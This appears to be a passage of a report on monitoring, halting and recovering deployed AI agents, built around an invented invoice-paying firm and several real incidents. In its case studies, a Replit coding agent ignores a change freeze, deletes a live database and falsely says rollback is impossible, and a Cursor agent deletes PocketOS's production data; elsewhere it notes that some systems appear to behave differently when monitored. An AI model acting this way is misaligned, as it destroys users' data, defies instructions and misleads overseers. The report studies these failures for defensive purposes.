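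The review also suggests that research has focused on the wrong problems. Nine sources reported trouble telling drift from ordinary variation, and 18 offered ways to help. Thirty reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills, but only ten offered ways to help with those. Fourteen sources proposed ways to cut the cost of monitoring, such as checking a sample or using a smaller model as the judge. However, cheaper tools do not give a firm an incentive to look for its own failures.

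Buyers have little evidence about which of these tools work. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated monitoring in live use. Most of the unevaluated claims came from vendors' websites. A firm should therefore plant faults and check that a monitoring product detects them before relying on it.

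Sidhu and colleagues offer the kind of detailed guidance that NIST's participants wanted. They advise firms to set a target time for detecting incidents, record both false alarms and missed incidents, and revise alert thresholds on a schedule and after every major change. These proposals are sensible and draw largely on existing standards and research, but the paper does not test whether firms that follow them detect more incidents.

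### Setting an alert threshold

An alert threshold has to be high enough that chance variation rarely triggers it and low enough to catch a real change quickly. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to raise an alarm the first time a figure calculated from the observations exceeds a bound. The firm chooses the bound to limit false alarms under normal conditions.

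The invented firm pays about 333 invoices a day, so an error rate of 1% means 3.3 errors a day on average. If errors occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* errors in a day:

P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

Here λ is the average number of errors, e is about 2.718, and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. Adding the probabilities for every count at or above the threshold gives the chance of an alert on any one day, and dividing 1 by that chance gives the average number of days until an alert. With a threshold of ten errors and λ = 3.33, the chance is about 0.0023, or one false alarm in roughly 430 days. If the error rate doubles to 2%, λ becomes 6.67 and the daily chance rises to 0.137, so an alert takes about a week on average.

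| Errors in a day that trigger an alert | One false alarm in about | Average wait if the rate rises to 2% | If it rises to 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 8 days | 1.5 days | First day |
| 8 | 48 days | 3 days | First day |
| 10 | 430 days | 7 days | First day |
| 12 | 15 years | 25 days | First day |

Any of these thresholds would detect a disastrous rise in errors, and they differ only in how they handle a modest one. Each day at a 2% error rate adds 3.3 errors, which cost about £500 at £150 each if the clerk stops none of them. If a false alarm takes £100 of staff time and the error rate doubles once a year, an alert at eight errors costs about £2,200 a year in false alarms and late detection, compared with £3,700 for an alert at ten.

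The firm might still choose ten, because it will watch more than one figure. With 20 independent measures that each give a false alarm every 430 days, staff face one about every three weeks. If each measure gave one every 48 days, staff would face one every two or three days and might soon stop investigating.

Very small rises in the error rate are easier to detect by counting errors over a longer period. At an error rate of 1.4%, the daily alert takes about 47 days on average to trigger, but the monthly total exceeds the acceptance record's limit of 130 about four times in five. Errors with a common cause arrive in clusters, which produce more false alarms than the Poisson formula predicts, so the firm should check its threshold against a few months of actual daily counts before relying on it.

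### When the firm sees only some errors, or sees them late

These figures assume that the firm learns of every error on the day it happens. Suppose instead that staff check a random 5% of payments, about 17 a day, and find every error among them. At 1%, they will find one error every six days on average. An alert at ten errors a day would almost never go off, even if a fifth of all payments were wrong, so the firm needs a different threshold:

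| Alert when the 5% sample contains | One false alarm in about | Average wait if the rate rises to 2% | If it rises to 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 errors in a day | 80 days | 22 days | 1 day |
| 3 errors in a day | 4 years | 7 months | 1.5 days |
| 9 errors since the start of the month | 15 months | 5 weeks | 3 days |

The waits in the bottom row assume that the change comes at the start of a month. A running monthly count has about the same false alarm rate as the full daily check, but takes five weeks instead of one to detect a doubling of errors. By then the agent has made over 120 extra wrong payments. A small sample is adequate for catching a collapse in performance but poor for catching a gradual decline.

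The clerk's targeted review finds more errors than a random sample of the same size, but its count is harder to interpret. If the clerk gets tired and misses more errors, the count falls and the agent appears to have improved. The firm can use the planted errors to check the clerk and the random sample to check the agent.

Detecting errors late can do more damage than checking only a sample of payments. Suppose the firm learns of errors only when suppliers complain, three weeks after payment. If the error rate jumps to 20%, the agent makes about 1,400 wrong payments before the first complaint arrives. At £150 each, these could cost £210,000, compared with £10,000 if the firm had noticed on the first day.

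Late reports also make recent performance look better than it is, because many of last week's errors have not yet been reported. To compare weeks fairly, the firm should count only the errors found within the same period for each week, such as 14 days after payment. For faster warning, it can track figures available immediately, such as the share of invoices that fail to match a purchase order. Naveed and colleagues list the reliability of such substitutes for error counts as an open problem, so the firm should occasionally check that the substitute rises when actual errors do.

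### Drift detectors and their false alarms

A drift detector compares recent data with older data, so it can work before anyone knows which payments were wrong. It might detect that invoice amounts have risen or that more invoices come from new suppliers. But common detectors can raise so many false alarms that they are useless.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public set of income data. Each day's records came from the same data as the reference set, so there was no drift. The population stability index, a popular measure, sorts values into bands and compares the share of records in each. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200 a day. Ten bands and 50 records leave about five records in each band, so chance alone can move the index past its usual alarm threshold. The invented firm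 could use the index on all 333 daily invoices but not on its sample of 17.

Another method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 and detected up to 90% of the days with drift. A third, maximum mean discrepancy, also gave very few false alarms, but with its default settings it detected almost no drift. A low false alarm rate is therefore not enough reason to choose a detector until the firm has also tested it on a real or planted change. Singh adds that a stricter statistical threshold reduces false alarms, but the counts in the paper's detailed results are identical with and without it.

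Testing too often also makes false alarms more likely. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it runs, the chance of at least one grows with every repeat. *Who Drifted* (2026) reran a standard test after each new observation and got false alarms in 75% of the drift-free runs on one dataset and 67% on another. A method designed for continuous checking reduced this to 3%.

Even a real change in the inputs may be harmless. A new office that orders more printer paper will change the mix of invoices without making the agent less accurate. Errors can also rise while the inputs stay the same, for example after a bad model update. A drift detector's alarm is a reason to check a larger sample of payments that day, but it should not by itself stop the agent.

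### Who receives an alert and what they do

A participant in NIST's workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A firm needs to decide this for every alert before the system goes live. The invented firm could send the ten-error alert to the accounts supervisor on duty, with a named deputy, and require a response within an hour, while the day's payments are still on hold.

The supervisor first checks that the errors are real, since a fault in the purchase order records can make correct payments look wrong. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) also advises checking automated alerts before treating them as evidence. The supervisor then checks whether the errors share a supplier, invoice layout or model version. If the errors are real, the supervisor suspends the agent's payments. If not, the supervisor records why the alarm was false so that the firm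 can adjust the threshold.

An alert sent to a shared mailbox has no owner in practice. *Litmus* requires a clear action for every alert. If nobody can say what the recipient would do in response, the figure belongs in a monthly report rather than an alert. Repeated alerts about one fault should reach the supervisor as a single alert, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that the rules for combining or silencing alerts must never hide severe cases or new kinds of problem.

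Staff and suppliers also need a way to raise an alert. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms were also more common in the AI services, at 11.0% against 3.8%. Nearly half of these services were still in development or preview, and many used monitors adapted from other kinds of software, so the gap may have narrowed. But users often found wrong or poor answers that the monitors had missed, and a supplier who calls about a missing payment can likewise reveal an error by the invoice agent.

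### Logs too large to search, and measures of activity

If the agent writes 50 log entries per invoice, the firm collects 500,000 a month. At one entry a second, a person would need about 139 hours to read them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors warn that agents' logs are often large, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes useful information hard to extract. The firm can keep a few searchable fields for every payment, such as supplier, amount, outcome and model version, and keep the full text only for errors, overrides and a random sample. This loses some detail, so the firm should keep everything for a few weeks before discarding any of it. It can test its records by asking an employee to reconstruct one old payment in ten minutes.

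Firms can also collect a lot of data without learning much about harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes data on how people use a system from data on its impact and on incidents. Usage data is easier to collect, so a dashboard tends to show mostly invoices processed, hours of uptime and alerts closed. All of these can improve while losses grow. A supervisor rewarded for closing alerts quickly will close them quickly, whether or not anyone has investigated. NIST's participants raised this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it.

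Sidhu and colleagues recommend recording the scope, frequency, duration and severity of harm. For the invoice agent, this means the number of suppliers affected, how often errors recur, how long each supplier waited for the right payment and how much money the firm failed to recover. These figures arrive later than usage data and need some work from the accounts team, but the firm needs them to tell whether the £10,000 limit still holds.

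### The privacy of staff and customers

A complete log of the agent's work also holds sensitive information about people, including suppliers' bank details, how fast each clerk works and how often each clerk overrides the agent. Clerks who think managers will use those figures in pay reviews have a reason to override less, which would weaken both their checks on the agent and the data. A customer service chatbot's log is even more sensitive, because customers may mention illness or debt. Removing names does not fully solve this, since Rao and colleagues note that the times and details of activity can be enough to identify someone.

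Sidhu and colleagues advise collecting only what the firm needs to detect and document incidents, replacing names with codes where possible and recording where the data goes. They acknowledge that this conflicts with keeping enough detail to trace what happened. The invented firm can reduce the conflict by reporting the clerks' catch rate only for the whole team, letting only an investigator match codes to names, and deleting the full text after a fixed period unless it relates to an open incident. It should also tell the clerks what it records and rule out using the data to rank them.

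### Using one AI system to watch another

A second AI model can process far more of the log than any person can. It can also check for problems that a fixed rule cannot detect, such as misleading chatbot answers. Naveed and colleagues found that this kind of check is now a prominent method of monitoring generative AI.

The monitoring model makes errors too, however. It may share the weaknesses of the model it monitors, especially if both come from the same provider, so it cannot replace the fixed checks on bank accounts and amounts. Rao and colleagues add that some systems appear to behave differently when monitored, so a report that finds no problems may not reflect how they behave the rest of the time.

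The model that judges the agent can also drift. If its scores fall, either the agent has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* distinguishes the two by tracking the judge's scores on a separate set of reference items, and the method detected 97% of the changes in the judge on one of two datasets. The invented firm could do something similar by mixing payments with known answers into those the judge reviews each week. A change in the judge's scores on the payments with known answers would mean that the judge had changed.

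## Stopping a system, responding to incidents and recovering

An alert about the invoice agent saves money only if somebody then stops the wrong payments. A *halt procedure* is the written steps by which named people stop an AI system and move its work elsewhere. Staff will use it rarely and in a hurry, perhaps on a day when the person who knows the agent best is on holiday, so the firm should settle the order of the steps in advance. For the invented firm they might be:

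| Step | In the invoice example |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Recognise the incident | The daily error count reaches ten, or a supplier phones about missing money |
| 2. Decide its severity | The supervisor compares the facts with a written list of levels |
| 3. Restrict or halt the system | The payment system refuses some or all of the agent's requests |
| 4. Revoke its credentials | An engineer cancels the agent's key |
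| 5. Preserve evidence | The engineer copies the logs, the invoices and the agent's memory |
| 6. Move work to a fallback | Clerks pay the urgent invoices by hand |
| 7. Repair the damage | Staff recover wrong payments and pay the suppliers who missed out |
| 8. Notify people | The firm tells suppliers, the provider, its insurer and any authority the law names |
| 9. Decide whether to restart | The finance director reviews the cause and the test results |

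Several people can work on different steps at once, but nobody should investigate the cause until the payments have stopped, or start repairs until the evidence has been copied.

### Severity levels

A severity level settles how fast staff must act and who may decide. It should reflect the harm that could follow if nobody acted, because most incidents have done little damage when someone first notices them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors tell organisations to develop and test incident response procedures but offer no severity scale, so each firm has to write its own. The invented firm could use three levels:

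| Level | Signs | First response | Who can order it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | A payment to an account missing from the supplier list, any sign of an attack, or errors in more than 5% of the day's payments | Halt the agent before investigating | Anyone on the accounts team |
| Serious | Ten or more apparent errors in a day, with no sign of an attack | Hold the day's payments and check the errors within an hour | The supervisor or deputy |
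| Minor | Errors on one supplier's invoices only | Pass that supplier's invoices to a clerk | Any clerk |

When the facts fit two severity levels, staff should choose the higher one, which they can lower later. Minor incidents need a deadline too. In Microsoft's records, Chen and colleagues found that low-severity incidents in generative AI services took the longest to resolve, because engineers often left them open. A small fault in how the agent reads one supplier's invoices may later affect invoices from other suppliers that adopt the same layout.

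### Who may order a halt, and on what evidence

Stopping the agent should take less authority than restarting it. A clerk who sees money going to a strange account should be able to stop the agent without first finding the finance director. The finance director should decide whether to restart it, because the director accepted the risk of running it.

The evidence needed for a halt depends on what a mistaken halt would cost. Suppose that halting the agent costs the firm £2,000 a day in overtime and late-payment charges. A fault that raises the error rate to 20% causes about 67 wrong payments a day, which at £150 each lose about £10,000. That is £9,500 more than on a normal day. Halting is worthwhile on average if

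probability that the fault is real × £9,500 > £2,000

The supervisor should therefore halt the agent if the probability is above about 21%, even though the alarm may well be false. The 5% line in the severity table follows from the same figures. Each extra percentage point of errors costs about £500 a day, so a halt pays for itself once the error rate reaches 5%, four points above its normal 1%.

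A firm cannot make this calculation for an attack, because nobody knows at the start how much the attacker can take. It should halt the system before investigating. It can also have software trigger the halt, as the agencies suggest, which helps at night and at weekends.

People will hesitate to halt an AI agent if a false alarm counts against them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that draws on 23 experts, points to European aviation, where the law requires people to report incidents and protects those who do. A firm can likewise require staff to halt the agent when they see a critical warning sign, and promise in writing not to penalise anyone who does so in good faith.

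### Halting all or part of a system

Like the limits on payments, a halt has to work from outside the agent. In the invented firm, the payment system first refuses every new request. An engineer then cancels the agent's key so that it cannot obtain new payment passes, and cancels any pass still in force. If the agent has copies or has created other agents, the engineer uses the register of agents to find and cancel their keys as well. Payments already waiting at the bank have to be cancelled separately. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, similarly recommends revoking credentials, blocking outgoing connections, freezing queues and taking a snapshot of the environment the agent runs in.

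A firm often doesn't have to stop the whole system. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes six ways to interrupt an agent. If the agent pays invoices, for example, the firm could *pause* it, *modify* a payment before it is sent, *narrow* the agent's powers to suppliers it has paid before, *defer* a doubtful payment, or *escalate* the payment to a clerk. The firm could also *roll back* the agent, returning it to an earlier saved state and, where possible, reversing what it has done since. One interruption can lead to another, as when a clerk who receives an escalated payment notices a pattern and narrows the agent's powers.

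The agencies similarly advise designing agents to keep partly working when some functions fail. The invoice agent could still match invoices and draft payments after it loses the ability to pay, which would leave the clerks with much less to do than if it stopped entirely.

A partial halt makes sense when the firm knows how far the fault extends. If every error involves one supplier's new layout, removing that supplier from the agent's work should be enough. If nobody knows why the errors are happening, a full halt is called for, because staff can only guess which part to stop. An attack also calls for a full halt, since the attacker may have other routes that the firm has not found.

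### How stopping can cause harm

Stopping an agent can leave a task half done. If the invoice agent has sent a payment but not recorded it, a clerk who takes over may pay the same invoice again. The clerk therefore needs the bank's record of payments as well as the agent's list of unpaid invoices.

Stopping a system may also harm other people who depend on its work. A small supplier that has to wait two weeks for its money may struggle to pay its own staff. Stopping an agent that makes payments usually keeps the money safe, but stopping a system that screens payments for fraud either lets every payment through unchecked or blocks them all. Because the least harmful state differs between systems, the firm has to choose one for each system before an incident.

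The *fallback* is the process that takes over the work. Suppose the firm's clerks can pay 120 invoices a day by hand, and 333 arrive each day. The backlog grows by 213 a day and passes 1,000 on the fifth day. The clerks can manage for a while if no more than 120 invoices a day are urgent, but they need a rule for choosing those invoices, based for example on due date and supplier size. They also need their own access to the bank and a list of invoices that does not come from the agent. A second AI agent could do more of the work, but if it uses the same model it may have the same fault.

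### Preserving evidence that can disappear

Engineers can usually reproduce an ordinary software failure by running the same program on the same input. An AI agent may not repeat a failure, because its behaviour can vary even when the input is identical. A few clean replays are therefore weak evidence that engineers have fixed the problem. If the failure happened once in 50 runs, they need about 150 clean replays to be confident that they have fixed it, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb.

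The material that caused the failure can also be lost. A web page may change after the agent reads it, and the agent's working context, all the text the model is using at that moment, may exist only while the task runs. Pustozerova and colleagues want firms to store that context in a form nobody can alter unnoticed, along with every change to the agent's memory, the versions of its tools and the identity it used for each action. They add that a log kept for six months, the EU AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems, may be deleted before anyone recognises an attack that built up slowly.

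Pustozerova and colleagues treat the cost of storing all this, and the conflict with data protection, as unsolved problems. Their list of what to record is an expert proposal that they have not tested in real incidents. A firm can keep the full material internally and disclose much less, since a detailed incident report could reveal trade secrets or personal data.

Staff who want to repair the agent quickly may destroy this evidence. For example, if a false bank instruction in the agent's memory caused wrong payments, they may delete the instruction immediately. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) advises isolating such material and recording where it spread before deleting anything. Otherwise, the firm may never learn where the instruction came from or which other agents copied it.

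### Finding the cause

The cause of an incident may be outside the firm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists three kinds of information that help investigators: logs of the agent's activity, system documentation and access, and details of the agent's tools. The model's provider may hold some of this, including the model's written reasoning and records of changes. The deployer should secure access to it in the contract, because a provider facing a claim for damages has little reason to volunteer it.

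Even with good records, one symptom can have several causes. Chen and colleagues found that infrastructure problems, including faulty processors that made models produce gibberish, caused 27.2% of the severe generative AI incidents they studied. Configuration errors caused 24.5% and software bugs 21.5%. A firm that sees strange output might blame the model when the cause is a broken machine at the provider. Pustozerova and colleagues describe failures in which each component works as intended but their interaction causes harm, so there is no single faulty part to replace.

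These difficulties may help explain why AI incidents last longer. Microsoft's generative AI incidents took 72% longer on average to bring under control than incidents in its other cloud services. The averages were 1.12 and 0.65 time units, though the company did not disclose the length of a unit. As with the detection figures, the gap may have narrowed since.

Engineers at Microsoft usually restored service without changing the code. Returning to an earlier version fixed 15.2% of the severe AI incidents, while code changes fixed only 7.6%. Staff also resolved incidents faster when they had a written troubleshooting guide. Some of that difference may arise because familiar faults are easier both to document and to fix, but a guide takes little effort to write.

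### Repairing the damage and telling people

The firm should first find every affected payment by checking all payments back to the last day when it can show the agent worked properly, which may be well before the first alert. It should then ask the wrong recipients for refunds and pay the suppliers who are owed money, starting with those least able to wait.

Wrong output may also have reached other systems. The agencies describe a hypothetical group of agents in which a small fault leads some to produce false statements that others accept as true. In the invented firm, a cash forecast might use the agent's payment records, and a fraud filter might have learned from them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* says that a repair can be no more complete than the list of things the faulty component influenced. If the firm corrected the payments but not the forecast, the forecast would still contain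 the error.

The firm should tell affected suppliers early, even before it knows the cause, so that they can watch their accounts and plan for a delay. An unexpected request to return money looks like fraud, so staff should phone suppliers on numbers the firm already holds. The firm should also tell the provider which model version was running and when the trouble began, because other customers may have the same fault. *SoK* also recommends keeping a timeline and a log of decisions, which will help the firm answer questions from its insurer and any regulator.

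### Deciding whether to restart

Firms often restart an agent by returning to an earlier version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that firms should test this procedure and keep everything the old version needs. Restoring the old instructions may not be enough if the agent's tools or memory format have since changed. Some effects outside the agent cannot be reversed, so the paper advises identifying the actions that cause them before switching on a new version.

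Restoring an old version correctly can still leave the system insecure. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of how agent systems save and restore their work, found that a system can restore each saved part accurately and still break the relationships between parts that kept it safe. For instance, a restored invoice agent might still hold an approval that a clerk has since withdrawn. The firm should cancel old approvals and issue new credentials before the agent resumes.

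Before the restart, the finance director should ask for a probable cause, a change that addresses it, and a test. For the test, the agent can go back to drafting payments while staff check 300 of them, about one day's invoices. If the firm allows no more than six errors, an agent with its normal 1% error rate will fail only about 3% of the time, and one that still gets 5% wrong will pass less than 1% of the time. But an agent with a 2% error rate will pass about 60% of the time, so the test can confirm only that the large fault has gone. The firm has to use the daily count to find any smaller faults after the restart. If nobody can establish the cause, the agent should resume with a lower payment cap or stay at the drafting stage. *SoK* also recommends turning each incident into a permanent test, which the firm can run before every later change.

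### Replit's coding agent, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using a coding agent from Replit to build an app for SaaStr, the community for software businesses that he founded. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

The system lacked a control separating development from live data. The agent was working directly on the database that held the real records, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Lemkin had also ordered a freeze on all changes and given eleven warnings in capital letters, but the freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and the agent kept making changes.

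Replit's rollback function limited the harm, though Lemkin nearly did not use it. The agent stated that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) described the recovery as manual. These accounts do not give the time between the deletion and its discovery, but Lemkin posted about both the deletion and the recovery on 18 July.

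Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly on 20 July. NDTV reported that he offered a refund and promised a review of the incident, separate databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's documentation now states that the agent's sessions connect to the development database and the published app uses a separate one. This separation removes the agent's ordinary route to live data, so it is a stronger control than a warning. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

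### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking management software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database while doing a routine task in its test environment. Crane, the company's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

Two controls failed. The access token PocketOS had created for managing web addresses also allowed its holder to delete live data. The hosting company, Railway, delayed deletions by 48 hours when customers used its dashboard but carried them out immediately when software requested them. Crane blamed Railway for not offering narrower tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replied that the company did offer them but conceded that the process for creating a token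 did not make the choice obvious.

Detection was fast, and Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane helped customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. A recent backup that PocketOS could restore by itself would have spared customers most of the disruption, while a faster alarm would have made almost no difference to them.

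Railway eventually recovered the database, Tom's Hardware reported. Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, regardless of the customer's settings, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups appear unavailable. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions by software and has also delayed the deletion of backups. Both companies would have suffered less if they had known beforehand which copies would survive and how long restoring the data would take.

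Crane gave much weight to a written "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Such a confession is poor evidence of a cause, because a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible answer that may or may not be true. The Replit agent's statement about rollback was equally confident, and it was false. The record of requests to Railway is much better evidence of what happened.

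### The ChatGPT uploads at CISA, summer 2025

Sakellariadis (2026) reported in Politico that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of CISA, the US agency that helped write the guidance on agents, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The report relied on four officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

The general block on ChatGPT did not apply to Gottumukkala because he had obtained special permission to use it. This exception was the weak point, because whatever limits came with it did not keep these documents out. Cyber Security News' *CISA Chief Uploaded Sensitive Documents into Public ChatGPT* reports that automated sensors flagged the uploads repeatedly in early August 2025, which suggests that detection was quick but that the first alert did not prevent further uploads. The harm was probably limited because other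 staff in the department could not use the tool and because the documents were marked "for official use only", a US government label for sensitive but unclassified material.

CISA's account differs. In a statement quoted by IBTimes UK's *DHS investigates Head of US Cyber Defence Agency Gottumukkala*, the agency said his use of ChatGPT was authorised, short-term and limited, and that he last used it in mid-July. If that is right, the uploads cannot have happened in August. The department held an internal review, but in its statement CISA announced no new control and only repeated that it blocks public AI tools by default.

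Senate Judiciary Committee chair Grassley (2026) wrote to CISA on 5 February 2026 to ask what the review had found and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents. Any firm should ask that second question within hours. A firm cannot undo an upload, so it responds by blocking further ones, asking the provider to delete the material, and treating the contents as disclosed. If the files contain passwords or prices, it can at least change the passwords and warn the people affected.

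These three cases became public because of a customer's posts, a founder's complaint and a leak to a newspaper. They show how controls fail, but not how often such incidents happen.

### A halt drill

*SoK* recommends regular tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident, to reduce the time they need to contain a real one. These exercises test whether people know who decides, but they can't show whether the key stops working, so the firm also needs to carry out the halt on a copy of the payment system.

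The invented firm's drill might begin at 10 a.m. on a Friday. In the scenario, a large supplier has changed its invoice layout, and the agent in the copied system starts to get 20% of payments wrong. The supervisor pretends to be on leave, so the deputy has to respond. A clerk, an engineer and the finance director take part, together with whoever deals with the bank and the provider's support desk. An observer plants the errors, keeps the time and gives no help.

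| What the observer times | Target | What counts as failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First wrong payment to alert | 2 hours | No alert before the bank would release the day's payments |
| Alert to halt order | 15 minutes | Nobody present knows that they may order a halt |
| Order to last accepted request | 5 minutes | The payment system accepts any later request from the agent |
| Order to complete copy of the evidence | 1 hour | The engineer cannot reconstruct a payment that the observer picks |
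| Order to first urgent invoice paid by hand | 4 hours | The clerk needs the agent to find or pay the invoice |
| Order to list of affected suppliers | Next working day | The list omits a planted error |

The two-hour target is realistic. At a 20% error rate, staff who compare payments with purchase orders as they go would find the tenth error after about 50 invoices, a little over an hour into the working day.

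The firm should write down the failure conditions before the drill and treat any one of them as a failed drill, even if response times are good. A missed time target is less serious, but the firm should still record the cause, assign an owner and set a date to repeat the drill. The observer should try every credential the agent has held, because one forgotten key can undo the halt. The firm should announce the first drill but not later ones, because staff who know that a drill is coming will respond faster than usual. Some drills should involve a false alarm or a fault at a single supplier, or staff may learn to order a full halt every time.

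### What a faster halt is worth

The fault costs the invented firm about £10,000 a day, so halting the agent after one day instead of ten saves about £90,000. The fallback costs the same in both cases if the repair takes equally long. The clerk's checks cannot make up for a slow halt, because the clerk sees only about 17 of the 333 payments each day. If the firm halts the agent before the bank releases the first day's payments, it may be able to cancel them and lose almost nothing.

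The speed of the halt also affects whether the finance director can accept the risk. With the payment cap and the clerk's review, the expected loss from ordinary errors was £8,700 a month, against a limit of £10,000. The £8,700 excludes rare faults. If a fault like this one happens every two years and the firm takes ten days to halt the agent, it adds £100,000 over that period, or about £4,200 a month, which brings the total to £12,900. With a one-day halt, it adds about £400 a month, and the total of £9,100 stays within the limit.

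## Which controls firms have in writing and in operation

The finance director can accept the risk of the invoice agent only if the firm can halt it in one day instead of ten. If an auditor asks for proof, the firm can hand over its written halt procedure, but that document doesn't prove that anyone can cancel the agent's key.

### Four levels of proof

A control is *written* when the firm has approved a rule or procedure. It is *installed* when the necessary software settings, permissions and people are in place, and *used* when staff and systems apply it in real work. It is *tested* when someone has tried it under realistic conditions, with a definition of failure set beforehand, and recorded the result. For the halt procedure, an auditor might ask for the following:

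| Level | Evidence of the halt procedure | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written | The approved and dated steps, with the names of those who may order a halt | Nobody has built the switch, or the named people have left |
| Installed | The payment system's setting for refusing the agent, and a list of the agent's keys that matches the register | Staff do not know about the switch or are afraid to use it |
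| Used | Records of past halts, and of every alert that should have led to one | Past halts were easy cases, in office hours |
| Tested | The observer's times from the last drill, the failures found and proof that someone fixed them | The system has changed since the drill |

Firms do not always reach these levels in order. An owner who personally checks every payment is using an unwritten control. If a firm has never needed to halt its agent, a drill is the only good evidence that it can. Even controls in frequent use need testing. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment answered permission requests throughout their sessions but missed most of the dangerous commands.

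Two of the incidents from 2025 and 2026 show what can go wrong at the lower levels. Jason Lemkin's freeze on changes existed only in writing. Railway had installed a delay on deletions, but requests from software bypassed it. A test would have shown this before PocketOS lost its database.

The auditor, not the firm, should choose which cases to examine, because a firm will naturally offer its best example. Even then, a small sample can miss failures. If the auditor picks 25 payments above £600 and finds a clerk's approval for every one, approvals could still be missing from up to about 12% of such payments, according to the 3/*n* rule.

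### AI security practices in UK businesses

The best evidence on ordinary firms comes from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the survey, 31% of businesses use AI, are adopting it or are actively considering it. Of these, 24% have cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks, 38% have none but may introduce them within a year, and 31% have none and no plans for any.

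The polling company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses for the survey between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. It chose them at random and weighted the answers to match the UK's mix of businesses by size, sector and region. The results are therefore far more representative than those of most surveys on AI security, which question specialists at larger firms. The business sample excluded sole traders and public bodies such as councils. Ipsos asked only about a third of the businesses about AI security practices, so the 24% has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points.

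The question was broad. According to DSIT's technical report, interviewers asked whether the organisation had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place" for the risks of AI. A firm could truthfully answer yes whether it had a tested halt procedure or only a one-line rule against pasting passwords into a chatbot. The 24% is therefore the share of firms with at least one control, and how well those controls have been proven is unknown. It also leaves out controls against ordinary errors, so a firm that checks its agent's payments for mistakes but has done nothing about attacks should answer no. DSIT describes the 38% as planning to introduce practices, but these firms said only that they "may" do so.

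The 31% is made up of the 21% of businesses that had adopted AI tools, the 4% that were in the process of adopting them and the 6% that were only considering it. Even if every firm with AI security practices was an adopter, only about 35% of adopters (24% × 31 ÷ 21) would have such practices. At least 64% of adopters therefore had no such practices or did not know of any.

These figures mostly describe very small firms, because 81% of UK businesses with employees have fewer than ten. Large businesses are more likely to have adopted AI tools (45%, against 21% overall), and 76% of them have a formal plan for responding to cyber incidents, compared with 21% of the smallest businesses. AI practices probably vary with firm size in a similar way, so the 24% figure is a poor guide to what a bank or a supermarket chain does.

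The way firms handle AI also does not clearly differ from the way they handle security in general. Across all UK businesses, 36% have a formal cyber security policy, 25% have an incident response plan and 13% paid for or ran a penetration test, a deliberate attack on their own systems, in the past year. Many small firms have nobody to do this work. Ipsos spoke to the people whom firms identified as most responsible for cyber security, and in the smallest businesses only 3% of them worked in an IT role.

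### Written policies

Written AI policies are more common in surveys of specialists. ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors and security staff, reported in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier. Another 30% had a limited policy and 25% had none.

IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports a survey of 113 chief information security officers (CISOs) in which 66% had a dedicated AI policy. A dedicated policy need not be comprehensive, so the closest comparison is the 68% total for ISACA's two kinds of policy. Together, the surveys suggest that about two-thirds of these organisations have some form of written AI policy.

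Many firms rely on a written policy as their main protection. The security vendor Netskope (2026) surveyed 1,253 cyber security professionals and found that 31% relied mainly on written policy and on staff following it, while 11% had no protection. Only 23% enforced their rules at the point where an AI system acts, as the invented firm's payment system does.

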